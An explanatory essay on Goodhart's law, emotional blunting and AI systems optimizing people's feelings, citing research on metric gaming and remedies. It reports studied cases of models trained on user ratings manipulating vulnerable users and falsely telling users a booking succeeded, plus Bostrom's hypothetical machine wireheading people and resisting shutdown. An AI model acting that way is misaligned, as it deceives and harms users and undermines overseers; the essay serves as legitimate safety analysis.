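Subtracting negative from positive feeling fixes part of the problem. In Tom's ordinary week, blunting no longer improves the score, which stays at 0. In a better week, with a promotion worth +3, blunting lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.125. But elation raises the new score. Raising Tom's baseline by 3 gives a score of 3, and he then feels mildly pleased after quarrelling with his brother. The score doesn't indicate when to stop raising his mood, and the mood questionnaire in the Parkinson's case had the same problem.

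Blunting can also raise a person's net feeling score when life is painful. With events of +1, −1, −2 and −2, Tom's average is −1, and halving his responsiveness raises it to −0.5. A treatment that blunts feeling may be right for someone in a crisis, but if De las Cuevas is right about how blunting changes with recovery, the same treatment may be wrong for that person a year later.

The model leaves out a lot. A numb man may let friendships lapse, which changes the events he responds to. A single number for responsiveness is also too crude to describe the negative bias found in depression. The number describes feelings, while reinforcement sensitivity in the volunteer experiments describes choices.

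### Which version of Goodhart's law applies

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons a measure can fail as a target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant is mostly about luck. Suppose a clinic tries ten stimulation settings on a patient and keeps the one with the lowest depression score. That setting is probably good, but the patient may also have been having a good day, so the next score will tend to be worse. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. The effect is fairly harmless, because the clinic can expect a somewhat worse score and test again.

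In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. The Parkinson's patient's mood score followed much the same pattern, since a small improvement was harmless but a huge one was harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to problems in the theory of AI agents, points out that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger. A system can therefore look fine in tests at mild settings and still fail at stronger ones.

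Causal failures happen when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't improve the goal. A teacher who alters exam marks raises the marks without teaching anyone anything. The same thing happens when Tom reports fewer bad feelings without having fewer. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions that cut the connection between the goal and the measure by changing something that lies between them. Halving Tom's responsiveness partly does this, because his responsiveness lies between what happens to him and how bad he feels. As it approaches zero, his score contains less and less information about his life. Tom's case doesn't fit perfectly, because in their simple model the goal can stay the same, whereas Tom also loses some of his joy.

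Adversarial failures involve somebody else with a different goal. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes English hospitals under pressure to meet emergency department waiting-time targets. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Some hospitals had kept people queuing in ambulances. A clinic that earned a bonus for every remission could similarly be tempted to coach its patients.

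*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* reasonably objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional category doesn't resemble what Goodhart was describing. The distinctions still matter in practice. Repeating a questionnaire helps if a low score was luck, but a blunted patient will get the same low score every time.

How bad the failure gets also depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are rare, and a high score remains a fairly good sign. If very large errors are more common, the options with the highest scores may mostly be the ones with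 the biggest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that in this case even a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking roughly the better half of the options, while one with a correlation of 0.99 is safe for picking the top 14%.

If the goal is net feeling, blunting is a weak failure in Tom's ordinary week, a strong failure in his better week and not a failure in his painful week. The same drug effect can therefore belong in different categories for different patients.

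El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that changes its user's tastes. It recommended items, each represented by a number, and the user said whether the next number should be higher or lower. Each item the user saw pulled their taste towards it. The researchers created 100,000 versions of the algorithm and gave each a true score, based on how closely it matched the user's current taste over 100 rounds. They also scored each version with a test that underestimated how easily tastes shift. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that did best on the test had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. This is a toy example, and the researchers don't present it as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows how a test can go wrong if it underestimates the system's effect on the person.

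*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers cases where a measure's error can depend on the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the measure gradually stops being informative but the goal keeps improving, which the paper calls benign. In another example, the largest errors come with the worst outcomes, and maximizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Blunting could resemble this second example if people's scores understate what they have lost by more as they become more numb. To find out, researchers would need to know how large such errors get in real patients, and the surveys of blunting don't provide that.

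### Machines told to make people happy

AI researchers were arguing about happiness as a target long before chatbots became popular. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed first teaching simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into far more intelligent machines as their basic emotion, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever actions produced it.

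Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, saw some of the danger himself and warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward it for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He took a mother's love as his model, since a mother values each of her children and gives her energy to whichever one needs it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied on a mailing list in 2003 that Hibbard's goal "gets satisfied by euphoride", apparently an imaginary pleasure drug. He added that tiny mannequins with happy faces would satisfy it too. Hibbard (2003) argued in the email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that a truly intelligent machine would have a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug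 addiction. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but that this never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

That describes Hibbard well, but it doesn't show how a machine would behave. A machine could know everything about happy families and still be reinforced by smiles. Hibbard values his wife for more than the sound of her voice, and the proposal needed a reason why the machine's values would grow in the same way.

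Yudkowsky later asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In the email *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do, so it wouldn't mistake smiley faces for human expressions. He also pointed to a newer design in which people's agreement would keep correcting how the machine classified who is human and who is happy.

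Better recognition would help if Tom were hiding his feelings, but not if the machine had changed what he feels, because a perfect judge of faces would correctly find that a blunted man looks less upset. Hibbard eventually reached a similar conclusion in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he conceded that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and considered the argument about smiley faces moot after that. He was thinking of machines that maximize life satisfaction, but a machine that minimizes distress would have the same incentive.

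The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the problem to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He points out that programmers can't simply tell a machine to promote happiness, because a definition in code has to end in things like mathematical operators and memory addresses. This part of the argument has dated somewhat, because language models now learn from text how people use the word "happiness", without anyone defining it. But training still needs a reward that a computer can calculate, such as a count of thumbs-up ratings, so programmers still have to choose a proxy.

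A summary of Bostrom's book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes his best-known examples. A machine whose goal is to make people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If its programmers ruled out interfering with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A machine whose goal is to make people happy could put electrodes into their pleasure centres. Bostrom thinks it might understand that nobody wanted this but would still pursue its goal, and might use that understanding mainly to keep people from switching it off too soon.

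These examples are a little less strange given that electrical stimulation of the brain can already make people smile. But lasting bliss may be harder to produce than Bostrom's example suggests, because people can want more stimulation without enjoying it much. A machine that rated an electrode by how often people asked for more stimulation might rate it highly even if it gave little pleasure.

Bostrom's examples also assume a machine with overwhelming power, which no chatbot or implant has. The argument here needs only the weaker claim that a system can reach a goal about people's feelings by changing the people. Hibbard came to accept that claim.

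### Where the comparison with antidepressants fails

Chemists developed SSRIs by looking for molecules that block serotonin reuptake, not for whatever lowered a depression score the most. Companies then tested whether these molecules relieved depression. Scores affected which drugs regulators approved and how doctors set the dose, but only among a few drugs at a few doses. Selection this weak can keep a flawed drug in use, but it's unlikely to produce a drug that lowers scores because of gaps in the questionnaire.

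Blunting may simply be a side effect of antidepressants, like dry mouth, in which case it doesn't show a fault in the depression scale. It would show one if it helped to produce the good scores, but most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't. In Goodwin and colleagues' survey and in the Japanese one, patients with more blunting had worse depression scores. If numbness usually lowered the scores, this relationship should have been weaker or reversed. This isn't decisive, because depression itself makes people numb, which could hide a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

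A depression score is also unlikely to explain the apathy of the two patients with panic disorder. In cases like theirs, the drug causes the blunting, and a bad measure can only hide or prolong it. A better questionnaire would help doctors notice the blunting, but it wouldn't change the drug's effect.

AI systems differ because they can adapt to each person and influence what that person reports. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes a loop in which a system tries to influence someone, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. The implant at UCSF also worked in a loop, but it could adjust only the timing of its bursts of stimulation, whereas a chatbot can choose from an enormous range of things to write.

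In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and approved of answers that encouraged them, so the model learned to give such answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them from details of their background and encourage them, while still giving the others sensible advice.

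In another setting, the model learned to tell users that their trip was booked when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave better ratings for good news. This is like halving Tom's reports, since the rating improves but the user still has no ticket. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and offensive language than they had before training.

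The simulated users were language models too, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it happens with real customers. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained to maximize a learned score, the models of the time weren't capable enough to make such strategies likely, and the study's results might stop applying once models were.

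*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) puts the underlying problem into mathematics. The usual model of an AI's decisions has a fixed reward for each outcome. This paper adds a quantity θ (theta), which stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs or emotions and determines the reward. The chance of each next step is then:

T(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

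An action can therefore change what the person values as well as their situation. If an action makes Tom care less about his brother, their next quarrel will lower the reward less. The paper shows that existing training methods can systematically favour questionable influence of this kind. Its model doesn't specify whether to judge the result by Tom's values before the action or after it.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that companion apps frequently send emotionally manipulative messages when users are about to leave. These messages kept people talking longer, partly by making them curious and partly by provoking them. Nothing comparable happens when a patient decides to stop taking an SSRI such as sertraline. The study leaves open whether the messages cause lasting harm.

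### Remedies for AI designers

Designers can start by measuring pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately, which would reveal Tom's blunting. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures without combining them into a single score, because it's harder to game several at once. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria. However, elation scores very well on both measures of feeling. A limit on positive feeling might prevent that, but nobody knows where to set it, and it would also count against people who had just fallen in love.

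Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies so that their errors partly cancel out. This works best if the errors are independent. If blunting lowers distress scores and also raises life satisfaction scores by making people more easily satisfied, averaging the two measures won't cancel the error.

A test of responsiveness would compare how strongly someone reacted to particular events with how good or bad those events were. After blunting, Tom's reactions to the same events are half the size they were. Measuring only his mood swings would be misleading, because they also shrink when his problems get smaller. But the test requires someone to judge the events independently of his feelings, and its results can be ambiguous. A drug that corrected a negative bias might halve his reactions to bad events and leave his reactions to good ones unchanged, and his answers would then look the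 same as those of a man who was hiding half his distress. A system also shouldn't maximize responsiveness, since doubling Tom's would double his mean negative feeling to 1.5.

Asking people again weeks or months later can catch advice that felt good and turned out badly, but by then the system may have changed the person who answers. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "affective self-alienation" for a gradual change in which someone's emotional responses come to reflect an AI system's influence more than their own history. As in Ruth's case, the person may not notice what they have lost. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Designers could ask users at the start what they would hate to lose and show them their answers later, although people also change their minds for good reasons.

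Friends and relatives may notice changes that the user can't, as families did after brain stimulation, but they observe behaviour better than feelings. An emotionally blunted person who says the right things at a funeral may seem fine to everybody there. Relatives also have their own interests, and a chatbot company that asked them for reports would be collecting information about its users' private lives.

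Using another AI as the observer isn't a complete solution either. Williams and colleagues used language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. When they mixed in ordinary safety training instead, the models did better on safety tests without becoming much less harmful.

A brain signal trained on mood ratings misses whatever the ratings miss, and the treatment can also change the signal directly. *Prefrontal network engagement by deep brain stimulation in limbic hubs* reports that in two patients with depression, stimulating the subcallosal cingulate raised gamma activity in the amygdala more than stimulating the ventral capsule and striatum did. UCSF's device used amygdala gamma as its sign of low mood. If another device used the same sign but stimulated the cingulate, the stimulation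 might raise the signal and so trigger more stimulation.

Letting users set the goal respects what they want. Tom might ask for help worrying less and sleeping better, but also want to stay upset about his brother until they make up. The system would still need a way to check whether it was succeeding, and it could influence what he asks for next. A user's stated goal also gives little protection if the system is pursuing a different one. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions on tactics.

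Finally, designers can limit how strongly a system optimizes a score. The simplest way is to set a score that counts as good enough. Bostrom objects that a very capable machine might never stop, because it could never be completely certain that it had reached the threshold. That worry applies to machines with far-reaching plans, not to a doctor who leaves the dose alone once a patient is in remission or a chatbot whose training ends at a fixed point.

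Thomas and Uminsky mention another method, the quantilizer, which chooses at random from good options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 replies of the kind a careful counsellor might write, ranks them by expected approval and picks one at random from the top ten. It is less likely to send the single reply that exploits a user's weakness, but it will also miss some of the best replies. Its safety also depends on the drafts it starts with, because if most of them are flattering, the top ten will be too.

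Ending the training early has a similar drawback, because the model may stop improving at things users need. It may also come too late, since harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in Williams and colleagues' experiment. A designer would have to look for such behaviour from the first round and couldn't rely on users' ratings to detect it.
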